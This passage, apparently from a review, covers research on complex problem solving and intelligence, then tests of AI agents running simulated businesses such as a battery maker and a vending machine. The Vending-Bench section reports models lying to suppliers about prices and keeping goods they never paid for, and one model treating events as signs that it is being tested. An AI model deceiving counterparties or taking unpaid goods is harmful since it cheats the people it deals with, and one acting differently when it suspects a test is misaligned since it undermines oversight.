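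Süß and Kretzschmar also tested working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while processing it. Its correlation with success in FSYS was 0.32, almost as high as that of reasoning. But each explained only about 2% more of the variation in success once the other was taken into account, so they seem to contribute much the same thing.

### Beginners, experts and those in between

The correlation with intelligence could also rise and then fall as people gain knowledge. The Elshout-Raaheim hypothesis predicts that intelligence matters most when people know a moderate amount, because beginners have too little to reason with and experts can rely on what they already know. Detlev Leutner tested this in 2002 by having people work on the same classic microworld repeatedly, but the correlations did not follow the predicted curve, and about half were negative.

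Weise, Greiff and Jörn Sparfeldt tried again in 2020 with a series of five small systems. They measured prior knowledge by how often students used VOTAT, and students used it more often from task to task. As the hypothesis predicted, the correlation between intelligence and performance first rose and then fell, both when students explored the systems and when they steered them.

Part of that curve may simply come from the scoring. MicroDYN marks each answer right or wrong, so if most students fail the first task and most solve the last, scores on those tasks vary little and will tend to correlate less with intelligence than scores on the middle tasks. The finding also concerns knowledge of a method, so it doesn't show how familiarity with business affects performance in Tailorshop. It does fit Goode and Beckmann's result, since their participants who knew nothing of the system's structure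 were effectively beginners.

Stadler and colleagues had rejected the hypothesis in their meta-analysis. They reasoned that neither single nor multiple artificial systems draw on subject knowledge, so both should correlate equally with intelligence if the hypothesis were right, but the correlations differed. Weise objects that this comparison covers only people with little knowledge, so it can't reveal a curve in how the correlation changes with knowledge. If the correlation does change as people learn, the average of 0.43 partly reflects how experienced the participants were.

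### How much small systems resemble reasoning tests

Scores on small systems may correlate more highly with reasoning because these systems require more of it and less of anything else. In both a matrix item and a MicroDYN item, people compare cases that differ in one respect, work out a rule and apply it. A manager in Tailorshop has to reason too, but must also decide what to look at first and act before knowing enough.

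Records of what students do in MicroDYN support this account. In a 2017 study that Weise cites, students' intelligence scores correlated 0.48 with how often they used VOTAT at the start and 0.21 with how much their use of it increased over five tasks. Students with higher scores were also more likely to include a zero round. Weise and colleagues found in 2022 that more intelligent students tended to identify a system's own dynamics before drawing conclusions about the inputs, and that their diagrams were more accurate as a result. So more intelligent students do better in MicroDYN partly because they are better at finding a good way to experiment.

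In a further study, Weise and colleagues compared students who all used VOTAT consistently but differed in how many unnecessary rounds they added. These students had similar intelligence scores and similar success. Intelligence seems to help people find a method that works, but not to use it in the fewest possible steps.

The psychologists Georgios Rigas and Brehmer gave a broader version of this explanation. They argued that hidden information, change over time and conflicting goals require mental processes that intelligence tests don't, which would lower the correlation. The averages in the meta-analysis fit this, since the simplest systems had the highest correlation. But Gonzalez and colleagues reported in 2005 that intelligence correlated substantially with performance in two microworlds, from 0.33 to 0.82 depending on the microworld and the test, although the two microworlds were similar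 in these features. Predicting how much reasoning a microworld requires therefore involves looking at what people do in it as well as its features.

No study has yet separated these explanations by varying one while holding the others constant. The categories in the meta-analysis are too coarse to separate them. Süß and Kretzschmar point out that Stadler and colleagues put FSYS in the same class as a virtual chemistry laboratory, although prior knowledge helps only in the laboratory. Other researchers could sort the studies differently, since metaSEM's data set *Correlations from Stadler et al. (2015)* lists the microworld, the intelligence test and the correlation for each sample.

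### Is there a separate ability?

A correlation well below 1 between complex problem solving and IQ could mean that problem-solving tasks measure an ability that intelligence tests don't, but it could also reflect knowledge, luck or familiarity with one particular program. Süß and Kretzschmar set four conditions for recognising a new ability: stable scores, agreement between different tasks, a common core that established abilities don't fully explain, and incremental validity, meaning that the scores improve predictions made from established measures.

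Lifelike microworlds do poorly on the first three. Tailorshop scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.65 for creativity and 0.90 for reasoning, and intelligence and prior knowledge explained all of the stable part. Werner Wittmann and colleagues gave university students three microworlds: Tailorshop, a power plant, and a high-technology company with more than 2,000 variables. Scores on the three correlated with one another at only 0.22 to 0.38. Each microworld's reliability was much higher than this, so a good deal of what it measured was specific to that system.

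The three microworlds still had something in common, which a later analysis of the same data modelled as a single factor. General intelligence predicted this factor with a weight of 0.54, reasoning with 0.76 and creativity with 0.25. Because the model treats these three predictors as unrelated to each other, squaring each weight gives its share of the factor's variation. The shares add up to about 93%, which leaves almost nothing for a separate ability to explain.

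Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there is insufficient evidence for a distinct complex problem solving (CPS) ability. They base this mainly on lifelike microworlds, and they accept that such tasks may still predict success in real life somewhat better than intelligence tests alone. Kyllonen and colleagues reach a similar view of small systems and suggest treating CPS, in this narrow sense, as one kind of reasoning task, alongside matrices. If CPS instead includes everything that meets a list of criteria, reasoning is an important predictor of success, but the tasks need not measure any single ability.

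Kyllonen and colleagues also used a US Department of Labor database to compare expert ratings of what 691 occupations require. Jobs that require more complex problem solving also tend to require more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.86. Because this correlation is between job demands, it doesn't show that people who are better at one are better at the other. Surgeons, for example, need both knowledge and steady hands, but that doesn't mean knowledgeable people have steady hands. The ratings are also based on a broader idea of complex problem solving than microworlds are.

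The best evidence for a distinct CPS factor comes from tests made of small systems. *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills* cites research in which a factor common to three different CPS tests explained differences in school grades that reasoning did not. In a 2016 study of 227 university students, Kretzschmar and three colleagues compared two tests made of small systems with the same broad kind of intelligence test that the Berlin students took. Intelligence and CPS shared about 60% of their variation after allowing for measurement error, which leaves a substantial part of CPS unexplained.

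This remainder may be a real skill in handling dynamic systems, or it may be an artifact of the test. MicroDYN's items resemble each other so closely that Funke and colleagues suspect a "bloated specific", a factor that appears only because a test contains many nearly identical questions. In one study, using VOTAT and drawing correct diagrams correlated at 0.97 after correction for measurement error, so the two scores measured almost the same thing. People who had learned VOTAT at school could then appear to have a consistent ability that intelligence doesn't fully explain.

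### What CPS adds to predictions

A separate factor matters more if it predicts something. In *Complex Problem Solving. More than reasoning?* (Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke, 2012), 222 university students took MicroDYN and Raven's matrices. Their MicroDYN scores helped explain differences in their grade averages even after accounting for their matrices scores, but only the system knowledge score contributed, and the steering score added nothing. Schoppek and Fischer say such studies usually find that complex problem solving explains an additional 5% of the variation in school grades.

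Five per cent would be a useful gain, but how to interpret it depends on which intelligence test was used. A matrix test measures only reasoning with figures. If MicroDYN also requires reasoning with numbers, it may improve the prediction just because it covers a skill that the matrix test doesn't. Kretzschmar and colleagues tested this in a 2016 study. CPS explained up to 4% more of the variation in grades when they controlled only for reasoning with figures, but 0.7% more when they controlled for the whole intelligence test battery.

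Süß and Kretzschmar cite *Complex problem solving in educational contexts. Still something beyond a “good g”?* (Lotz, Sparfelt and Greiff, 2016) as a second exception to the usual finding that small systems improve the prediction of grades. A "good *g*" here means general intelligence measured broadly. These results suggest that much of the usual gain comes from using too narrow an intelligence test. They weaken the claim that MicroDYN measures something "beyond IQ" that matters for grades, but CPS tests may still be useful in schools, because a school may prefer an hour of MicroDYN to a whole intelligence battery.

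The correlation can also vary with the content of the reasoning test. In another sample of 253 people, reasoning and CPS correlated between 0.38 and 0.78 after correction for measurement error, depending on whether the reasoning test used figures, numbers or words. A researcher who used only the type of content with the lowest correlation could easily have mistaken CPS for a new ability.

Grades may also be a poor outcome to predict. Schoppek and Fischer observe that teachers award them on varied and poorly specified principles, and that problem solving is probably a minor one. An average over many subjects and years is also a much broader measure than a dozen similar items. Success at work is closer to what Dörner had in mind, and here lifelike microworlds have some evidence in their favour:

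| Outcome | CPS task | Intelligence measure | What CPS added |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grades, usual result | MicroDYN | Reasoning | 5% of the variation |
| Grades of 227 students | Small systems | Reasoning with figures | Up to 4% |
| Grades of the same students | Small systems | Broad battery | 0.7% |
| Supervisors' ratings of employees | Tailorshop | Reasoning | Correlation of 0.22 |
| Supervisors' ratings of police officers | Tailorshop | Reasoning | Correlation of 0.29 |
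| Days of training per year | Small systems | Reasoning | Correlation of 0.14 |
| Income | Small systems | Reasoning | Weight of 0.14 |
| Complexity of a person's job | Small systems | Reasoning | Nothing significant |

The figures for work come from Funke and colleagues. The correlations in the table control for reasoning, and must be squared to be compared with the percentages. A correlation of 0.22 means that Tailorshop explains about 5% of the variation in ratings that reasoning leaves unexplained, and 0.29 means about 8%.

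Martin Kersting's police study shows how little of this is unique to CPS. Kersting predicted supervisors' assessments of officers over 20 months from the officers' intelligence, their performance in two microworlds, and the knowledge they acquired while running them. Together these explained about 25% of the variation in the assessments. Intelligence uniquely explained 7.3% of the variation, microworld performance 3.9%, and acquired knowledge 3.0%. Much of the rest of the 25% was common to intelligence and knowledge. Kersting used short intelligence scales, which were less reliable than a full test, so part of the microworlds' apparent contribution may be intelligence that the scales failed to measure.

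Süß and Kretzschmar mention further studies in which adding FSYS to general intelligence improved predictions of educational and occupational performance. Gains of a few per cent can help an employer choosing among many applicants, but they fall far short of supporting Dörner's original charge that IQ tests miss most of what people need to act intelligently.

### The dispute over "less is more"

In *Sometimes less is more* (2015), Greiff and colleagues compared three tests that use small systems with Tailorshop, a classic microworld, and concluded that the small systems were more valid. The same 339 students completed 10 items from MicroDYN, 16 from the Genetics Lab and two from MicroFIN, and managed Tailorshop once. The three small-system tests correlated more highly with each other than with Tailorshop, and the researchers judged them better predictors of school grades.

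Funke and colleagues replied in 2017 that comparing 28 items with a single run was hardly fair. Three similar tests will correlate, so their correlation doesn't show that they measure CPS and the fourth test doesn't. One microworld also can't represent all the others, because they have so little in common.

A statistical problem may have made Tailorshop look worse than it was. Greiff and colleagues grouped its months into three parts and treated these as separate measurements of the same ability. Because the months depend on one another, the model overestimates the reliability of the run and corrects too little for measurement error. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.34 and the reliabilities are 0.67 for Tailorshop and 0.9 for the other test, the corrected correlation is 0.44. Overestimating Tailorshop's reliability as 0.96 lowers the corrected correlation to 0.37.

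The actual discrepancy was much larger. Greiff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between Tailorshop and reasoning, while two other studies that used comparable models had found 0.76 and 0.86. Funke and colleagues see this as a sign that the 2015 model didn't capture performance in Tailorshop properly. They say the dependence between months may be an important part of the explanation, but the simple calculation above suggests that it can't be the whole explanation. The 0.76 and 0.86 are also much higher than the 0.40 from Berlin. One possible reason is that a model based on several microworlds keeps only what they have in common, and Wittmann's data show that this is mostly intelligence.

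The results for grades were also less one-sided than the title implied. After Greiff and colleagues controlled for reasoning, the correlation with science grades was 0.13 for MicroDYN and 0.12 for Tailorshop, and neither was significant. MicroFIN had the highest correlation, at 0.22, but it did not differ significantly from Tailorshop's. Funke and colleagues point out that MicroFIN consisted of only two items, which is a problem for the argument that the advantage of small systems is that a test can include many of them.

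Kretzschmar objected that the comparison gave small systems another advantage. Greiff and colleagues scored what students had learned about the small systems, but in Tailorshop they scored only how well students managed the factory. In the Berlin experiment, once reasoning and earlier knowledge were taken into account, success in running the factory had almost no relation to how much students knew about it afterwards. Since only the knowledge score predicted grades in the study by Wüstenberg and colleagues, a Tailorshop knowledge test might have predicted them too.

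Funke and colleagues judge that small systems predict science grades slightly better than Tailorshop does, because the items are essentially small scientific experiments, and that Tailorshop predicts success at work slightly better. The first claim is plausible, but the second relies on comparing correlations from separate studies, with different people, jobs and intelligence tests. To test the second claim, researchers would have to give the same employees several runs of more than one lifelike microworld, a set of small systems and a broad intelligence test, and then follow their careers.

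## AI agents in management simulations

The tests of AI agents most similar to Tailorshop put an agent in charge of a simulated business, such as a battery maker, a production line, a warehouse or a vending machine. The agent makes decisions step by step, sees the results, and usually has to earn money without knowing the simulation's equations. It is often hard to say how people would have done, because the human comparison groups range from a few hundred students and managers to a single person, and some tests have none.

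In an early trial in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and 344 Asian students and bank managers ran companies in a simulation of the US car industry. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, GPT-4o did better on almost every measure than the two best students and the two best managers. But the simulated board dismissed it sooner than any of the students, because it pursued short-term growth and profit and was unprepared when the market slumped. The managers made the same mistake. GPT-4o is long out of date, but later tests have also examined whether an agent will accept lower profits now to do better in later years.

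### Eight years at a battery company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source, on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets 14 numbers, seven for each technology: a sales forecast, a price, and the spending on each of five lines of research. Total research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue.

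Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push prices down, and sales of the established batteries fall whatever the player does. Supercapacitors sell poorly until research brings them past a threshold, which takes several years of concentrated spending. After that, their sales can grow very fast. If the player ignores supercapacitors, the company shrinks, but spending too much on them too early leaves too little money for the battery business that funds the research. The simulated company can also dismiss the player, for example after three loss-making years in a row or for selling only half the forecast amount in any year.

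Back Bay Battery has all five features of a complex problem. Its many variables are linked, the market changes by itself, research has hidden and delayed effects, and the goals conflict. As in Lohhausen, nobody tells the player which goal matters most. The models, however, never had to decide what to look up, because a program collected all the available information each year and passed it to them.

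Teaching materials for the simulation are public, so a model might have memorised how to win. When Allen and McDonald asked six models about Back Bay Battery by name, four described it in detail. For the test, they therefore rewrote the briefing and disguised the names, calling the company "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor a "Quantum Storage Cell". None of the six models could give useful advice about an "EnergyCo" simulation. A model might still recognise the general pattern of an ageing product and a promising new one, but Allen and McDonald wanted to test how well models apply such general knowledge.

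The score combines total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors. (Total revenue leaves out that last amount, to avoid counting it twice.) Each measure is rescaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The composite score is the average of the three scores. Suppose one model gets 0.8 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors, and another gets 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The first averages 0.40 and the second 0.53, although the first made more profit. As with Ines and Karl's shirt factories, the ranking depends on how much weight each goal gets.

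The human comparison group was 249 second-year MBA students at a leading US university, who played the simulation between 2018 and 2025. Allen and McDonald used only each student's first full run, so neither the students nor the models had practised. The students spent one to two hours on the simulation, outside class. They were taking a course on innovation, which probably led them to expect a new technology to overtake an old one. Those in the later classes could have used ChatGPT, although their instructions forbade it. Allen and McDonald therefore treat the student average as context rather than a strict comparison.

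### Why the newer models did worse

Early models such as GPT-3.5 scored far below the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored above the student average, led by OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most advanced models of mid-to-late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both the earlier models and the students. Open-source models generally did much worse than proprietary ones.

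Up to a point, models that answered more science questions correctly also ran the battery company better, but among the newest models, higher science scores went with worse results. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned high profits but very little from supercapacitors. In one run GPT-5 decided to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times", where QSC is short for the disguised name of supercapacitors. Allen and McDonald conclude that a bias towards the established business partly explains the decline. They suggest that AI companies may be optimising their models for tests of science, coding and conversation at the expense of planning under uncertainty.

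They also mention an argument by the management scholars Felin and Holweg that AI imitates patterns in past data, while good strategy needs a theory about the future. But this limitation would apply equally to o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are also language models, so it can't explain why some models did so much better than others. Release dates don't fully explain the differences either. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 fell below the student average.

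Two further experiments help test the explanation. In the first, Allen and McDonald switched to an easier mode in which the company can't dismiss the player. GPT-5 and o3 still earned high profits but little from the new technology, so early dismissal was not the whole problem. But the newer GPT-5.2 came first in this mode, and o3-mini, which had won the main test, did noticeably worse than before. Allen and McDonald found that o3-mini had often done well in the main test by pricing cautiously, which avoided dismissal, while investing very little in supercapacitors. It had therefore shown little of the foresight that the simulation is supposed to reward.

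In the second experiment, Allen and McDonald told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so misreading the open-ended goal as an instruction to make money does not fully explain their earlier results. With the new instruction, o3-mini and similar models did much worse because they overspent on the new technology and lost their jobs early. Allen and McDonald suspect that the more advanced models follow instructions more rigidly, which is a disadvantage when the goal is vague.

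There is good evidence that several leading models of 2025 invested too little in the future. The evidence for a general decline is weaker, since one of the newest models came first once the threat of dismissal was gone. Allen and McDonald ran their last tests in December 2025, and the project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, shows the same rise and fall. Neither the tests nor the results page covers models released later in 2026.

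Neglecting a new technology to protect an old one is a well-known mistake of established companies, and the designers built the simulation around it. The mistake resembles the errors of people in lifelike microworlds who judge an action by its immediate effect. But those people often overlooked delays, whereas GPT-5 noticed the delay and gave it as a reason not to invest. The models also stuck to one course, unlike the mayors of Lohhausen who jumped from topic to topic.

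### A production line with a delay

The 2026 pilot study *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* used a much simpler system. People and ChatGPT agents each acted as a production manager for 25 simulated days. Each day, they chose how much work to feed into a process with two stocks in series so that its output would match a target. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's law.

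Little's law applies to anything that items enter, stay in for a while and leave, such as a shop or a production line. In a steady state:

average number of items inside = items leaving per day × average days each item stays

If a manager knows how long items stay in a process, Little's law gives the amount of work the process must hold to produce the desired output. The rule is to bring the process to that level and then replace only what leaves.

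Suppose a line has two stages, and each passes on half of what it holds every day, so an item spends an average of two days in each stage and four in total. Each stage holds 80 items, so the line delivers 40 a day, but the target is 100. By Little's law, the line must hold 100 × 4 = 400 items to meet that target, and it holds only 160.

One manager looks only at the output and raises each day's input by the amount still missing. Another follows the rule. On day 1 the second manager feeds in 280 items, which replaces the 40 that leave and adds the missing 240. The figures are invented and rounded:

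| Day | Input, watching output | Output | Input, following the rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 280 | 40 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 205 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 220 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 198 | 123 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 141 | 156 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 66 | 175 | 100 | 100 |

The first manager keeps adding work because the output is still too low, forgetting the work already on its way. By day 7 the line delivers 175 items, and the manager has to cut the input sharply, which will later cause a shortage. Students made the same mistake with the cold-storage depot. A more patient manager, who set the input to 100 on day 1 and left it there, would avoid the overshoot but still deliver only 93 items on day 7. The same reasoning applies to real lines, though they rarely settle as neatly as this one does under the rule.

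The system in the experiment changes on its own and responds with delays, but it has few variables and only one goal, so it is closer to a small system than to Tailorshop. Beating people is also a low standard, since people are known to handle accumulating stocks badly. The agents' poor results are consistent with the same misunderstanding of stocks, but a score alone can't show whether an agent forgot the work in progress or made some other mistake. The experiment was a pilot, so it can't establish how large the agents' lead over people is. Its practical advice is to look for more specialised tools for such systems.

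Delays cause more trouble when several companies depend on one another. When a shop sells slightly more than usual, it orders a little extra. Its wholesaler takes this for a lasting increase and orders more still, and the factory ends up with a large swing in demand. In *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents ran such a chain and made it less efficient by ordering short-sightedly and in their own interest. Sharing information between the companies helped. The researchers see the agents' behavior as reproducing human coordination failures, although no people took part in their simulation.

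### People, models and algorithms order stock

An inventory manager faces the same delay with the added problem of not knowing what customers will want. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built a test of 1,320 cases from artificial and real sales data. In each case, the manager orders a single product period by period, and stock changes as follows:

next stock = the larger of 0 and (stock + arrivals − demand)

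If a business has 30 units in stock, receives 20 more and has customers who want 60, it sells 50, loses ten sales and starts the next period with no stock. Each sale earns a fixed profit, and each leftover unit costs money to store. Demand may change suddenly or follow the seasons, and in some cases orders arrive late or never. The cases change on their own and some information is hidden, but they involve few variables and a single goal.

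The standard approach to managing stock is an algorithm that estimates demand from past sales, then calculates a target stock level based on that estimate, the expected delivery time and the cost of running out. If a sale earns 4 and storing a unit for one period costs 1, running out costs much more than having too much, so the algorithm sets a high target. Baek and colleagues compared this algorithm with language models and with combinations of the two. They also had 69 people play three of the cases in a classroom. Each person played one case in each of three ways, always with some help from the algorithm.

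| Cases | Who decides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,320 | Algorithm | 0.445 |
| All 1,320 | Language model | 0.494 |
| All 1,320 | Algorithm, using the model's forecasts | 0.501 |
| All 1,320 | Model, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.538 |
| Three in class | Algorithm | 0.376 |
| Three in class | Person, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Three in class | Model, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
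| Three in class | Model with the algorithm's advice, guided by a person | 0.464 |
| Three in class | Person, after seeing the model's advice | 0.534 |

The scores are normalised profits, and those for all 1,320 cases come from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The fairest comparison is between the person and the model given the same advice from the algorithm. The person scored 0.466 and the model 0.482, a difference too small to mean much. Because nobody played without advice, the experiment can't show how people and a model would compare working alone.

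People and the model did better together than either did alone. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of participants did better with AI advice than either they or the AI would have done alone. The model was good at detecting shifts in demand and had relevant background knowledge, such as that swimwear sells in summer. But it sometimes failed to account for orders still in transit, and sometimes treated random variation as a real change in demand. People tended to step in when the model's reasoning was poor, such as when it did not detect that an order had been lost.

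Both of the model's weaknesses resemble human ones. It loses track of outstanding orders, as managers do when they watch only the output, and it reacts to random variation, much as people tend to act on the latest feedback.

Models can also match people's results while behaving very differently. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). In one task, a newspaper seller orders each day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. People tend to order more after a busy day, even if the next day's demand is unrelated to it. The models' orders were much steadier.

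In another task, the participants sold items at auction and set a minimum price for each. The models earned an average of 33.0 to 34.5 per round and people 32.8, but people's minimum prices varied two to three times as much as the models'. Neither task is a complex problem, because nothing carries over between rounds. But the comparison shows that a similar average score is weak evidence of similar thinking, and that 40 agents based on the same model are a poor substitute for 40 people, even when each agent has the age, gender and field of study of a different person.

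### A year with a vending machine

The best-known long test of an AI agent's business skills is Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent had to stock a simulated vending machine, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods. The one person tested for comparison used the same kind of text interface for five hours and ended with $844.

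This person's run covered only 67 simulated days, and one run by one person can't represent people in general. The models' results also varied greatly from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with only $476, and even the best models sometimes failed to sell a single item. Backlund and Petersson thought people would probably vary much less, but they couldn't check this because they tested only one person.

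The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is much harder. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and move goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat the agent, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

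Of all these tests, Vending-Bench 2 makes the agent do the most searching for information. It also has many linked variables, own dynamics and hidden information. The one feature it largely lacks is conflicting goals, because the instructions say that only the final bank balance counts. Several results were available by late September 2026:

| Model | Company | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
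| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

Andon Labs observes that the best models keep working steadily throughout the year and find goods at good prices. Losing track of the task, which ruined many runs in the first version, no longer seems to limit them.

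Even the best result is only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 a year that a strong human strategy could earn, according to *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI concludes that the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 by assuming that a good strategy would earn about $206 a day for 302 days, so the figure shows that the agents could do far better but does not measure human performance.

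The bank balance also doesn't show how an agent earned its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for. An agent that negotiated honestly might get worse prices and a lower score, but lying is not necessary for success, since according to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most.

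Another problem is that an agent may realise it is taking a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. The model remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

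The suspicion was partly correct, since the designers had included cheating suppliers and bankruptcies. Remembering the paper did not lead to a good result, and it is unclear how much the suspicion contributed to the small orders. Some of Dörner's participants also began to discuss the experiment's purpose, though they did so when their town was failing. Allen and McDonald's disguised names would prevent an agent from recognising a test by name, but not from noticing that its world looks artificial.

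*AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer tests that extend the same idea, including RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench, in which an agent runs up to four online shops with a shared warehouse. The shared warehouse links decisions, since goods sent to one shop are no longer available to another. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, so each agent's best price depends on what the others charge.

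In late November 2026, Andon Labs moved from simulations to real companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales. Some businesses that made sales lost more. One that printed funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' results page, *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

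This ranking rewards a manager for not investing, as does the count of months with rising cash in Tailorshop. Few human founders would have made a profit in 77 hours either, and Andon Labs did not compare the agents with any.

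## AI agents finding out how an unfamiliar system works

An agent that runs a simulated vending machine can draw on what people have written about shops. To test how well agents learn an unfamiliar system, researchers need tasks in which such knowledge is of little use. Dörner's group built such a task in the 1990s to compare people with its own program, PSI.

### Needs and emotions in a program

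PSI is a theory of how people regulate their actions, and part of it runs as a computer program. Dörner and Güss (2013) present it as a single formal model of thinking, motivation and emotion. It therefore partly answers Gonzalez's objection that Dörner's theory of complex problem solving is too imprecise to turn into an algorithm.

The program acts because it has needs. *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Burger and Dörner, 2017) lists five: existential needs (hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain), sexuality, belonging to a group, certainty and competence. The need for certainty grows when the surroundings become unpredictable, and the need for competence grows when the program can't cope with a problem. Which need takes control depends on how strong it is and how likely the program is to satisfy it. Suppose the program multiplies the two. A thirst of 0.6 with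 a 0.9 chance of finding water gives 0.54, while a hunger of 0.8 with a 0.5 chance of finding food gives 0.40, so the program looks for water even though its hunger is stronger.

Emotion in PSI is a change in how the program processes information. *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (Dörner and Starker, 2004) describes two of the settings involved. Arousal is the general readiness to act, and the resolution level is how finely the program perceives, remembers and plans. A sudden loss of competence raises arousal and lowers resolution. The program then recalls only some of its possible actions, plans roughly and takes risks. Dörner and Starker say this mode could be called anger. It is much like the emergency reaction Dörner had seen in the mayors of Lohhausen.

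Güss and colleagues apply the theory to a participant in the firefighting simulation Winfire who couldn't work out how the helicopters picked up water. "Water thing is making me mad," the participant said as the forest burned. They infer that the participant's arousal was rising and their thinking was becoming coarser. The transcript fits the theory, but Güss and colleagues chose one passage from one person and interpreted it afterwards. A better test would be whether people in this state neglect side effects and long-term effects, as they predict.

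### People and PSI on the Island

Detje's *„Insel“* describes the computer game used to compare PSI with people. The player steers a robot called James around a volcanic island and collects nucleotides, an invented nuclear fuel. James has a steam engine, so it needs water and oil-bearing plants. Bad ground, falling rocks and sulphur fumes damage it. Some plants help it repair itself, but the player has to find out which. The island has 45 places joined by 150 connections, and the player gets no map. At each place the player can make James grip, sieve, suck, hammer or shake things, and some nucleotides appear only after the right treatment. The player loses five nucleotides for every wrecked robot.

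The Island has the main features of a complex problem. Thirst and hunger grow by themselves, much is hidden, and collecting fuel takes time away from finding water. Conditions differed slightly for people and PSI, although Detje calls them identical because PSI takes the place of the robot, James. People read James's thirst off a gauge, whereas thirst directly influences what PSI does. The designers also avoided anything that contradicts common sense, which helps a person who already knows that nuts contain oil.

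Detje's *PSI plays "island"* (1999) compares 29 people who played for an hour with 19 runs of PSI lasting 300 cycles each. PSI visited 29 places on average and people 31, and both collected about 40 of the 80 nucleotides. But PSI moved from place to place much more often and handled far fewer objects, while people tended to examine what was in front of them before looking for something new. PSI would have looked like a good model of a human player if Detje had compared only the totals.

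A later experiment compared 20 people with 20 versions of PSI over two hours. Each version had its own "personality" settings, such as how steeply arousal rises when a need grows. Dörner and Starker report a canonical correlation of 0.88 between people and programs across eight measures, including places visited, breakdowns and nuggets found. A canonical correlation weights the measures to make the two sets agree as closely as possible, which tends to exaggerate agreement in small groups. PSI also has many adjustable settings, so it can match a wide range of behaviour.

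Dörner and Starker then fixed arousal and resolution at a medium level in the same 20 programs. With both fixed, the programs collected far fewer nuggets and broke down more often. Letting arousal and resolution vary therefore helped the robot on the island, perhaps because a robot running out of water needs to act quickly, although Dörner blamed the same mechanism for ruining simulated towns. The comparison shows that adjusting the depth of thinking to the situation helps PSI, but not that a program needs emotion to do so, since another rule for making the same adjustments might have worked as well.

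### Games without instructions

Today's agents usually get their goals from written instructions, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides no instructions. The player sees a coloured grid, can press keys or click, and must discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, which introduce new rules or combine old ones.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, describe a game's rules as a list of mechanisms, each with a condition and an effect:

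if the condition holds for the current state and action, then certain variables take new values

In the game BP35, the effect of a key depends on the current state, as in the automata of MicroFIN. For example, pressing left moves the player one cell if that cell is clear, but the player stays put if a solid block is there. Clicking a green support removes it.

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by comparing the number of actions they take with the number people take. An agent that finishes a level after hundreds of aimless moves gets less credit than one that finishes it as directly as a person would. Exploratory moves therefore count against the agent, whereas a MicroDYN participant can try as many rounds as the time allows.

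Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and planning. VISTA stores past screens so that the model can look them up. Schema has the model build an executable copy of the game's rules. OPINE-World does something similar and checks the copy against recorded play. Liu and colleagues collected published runs on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in all:

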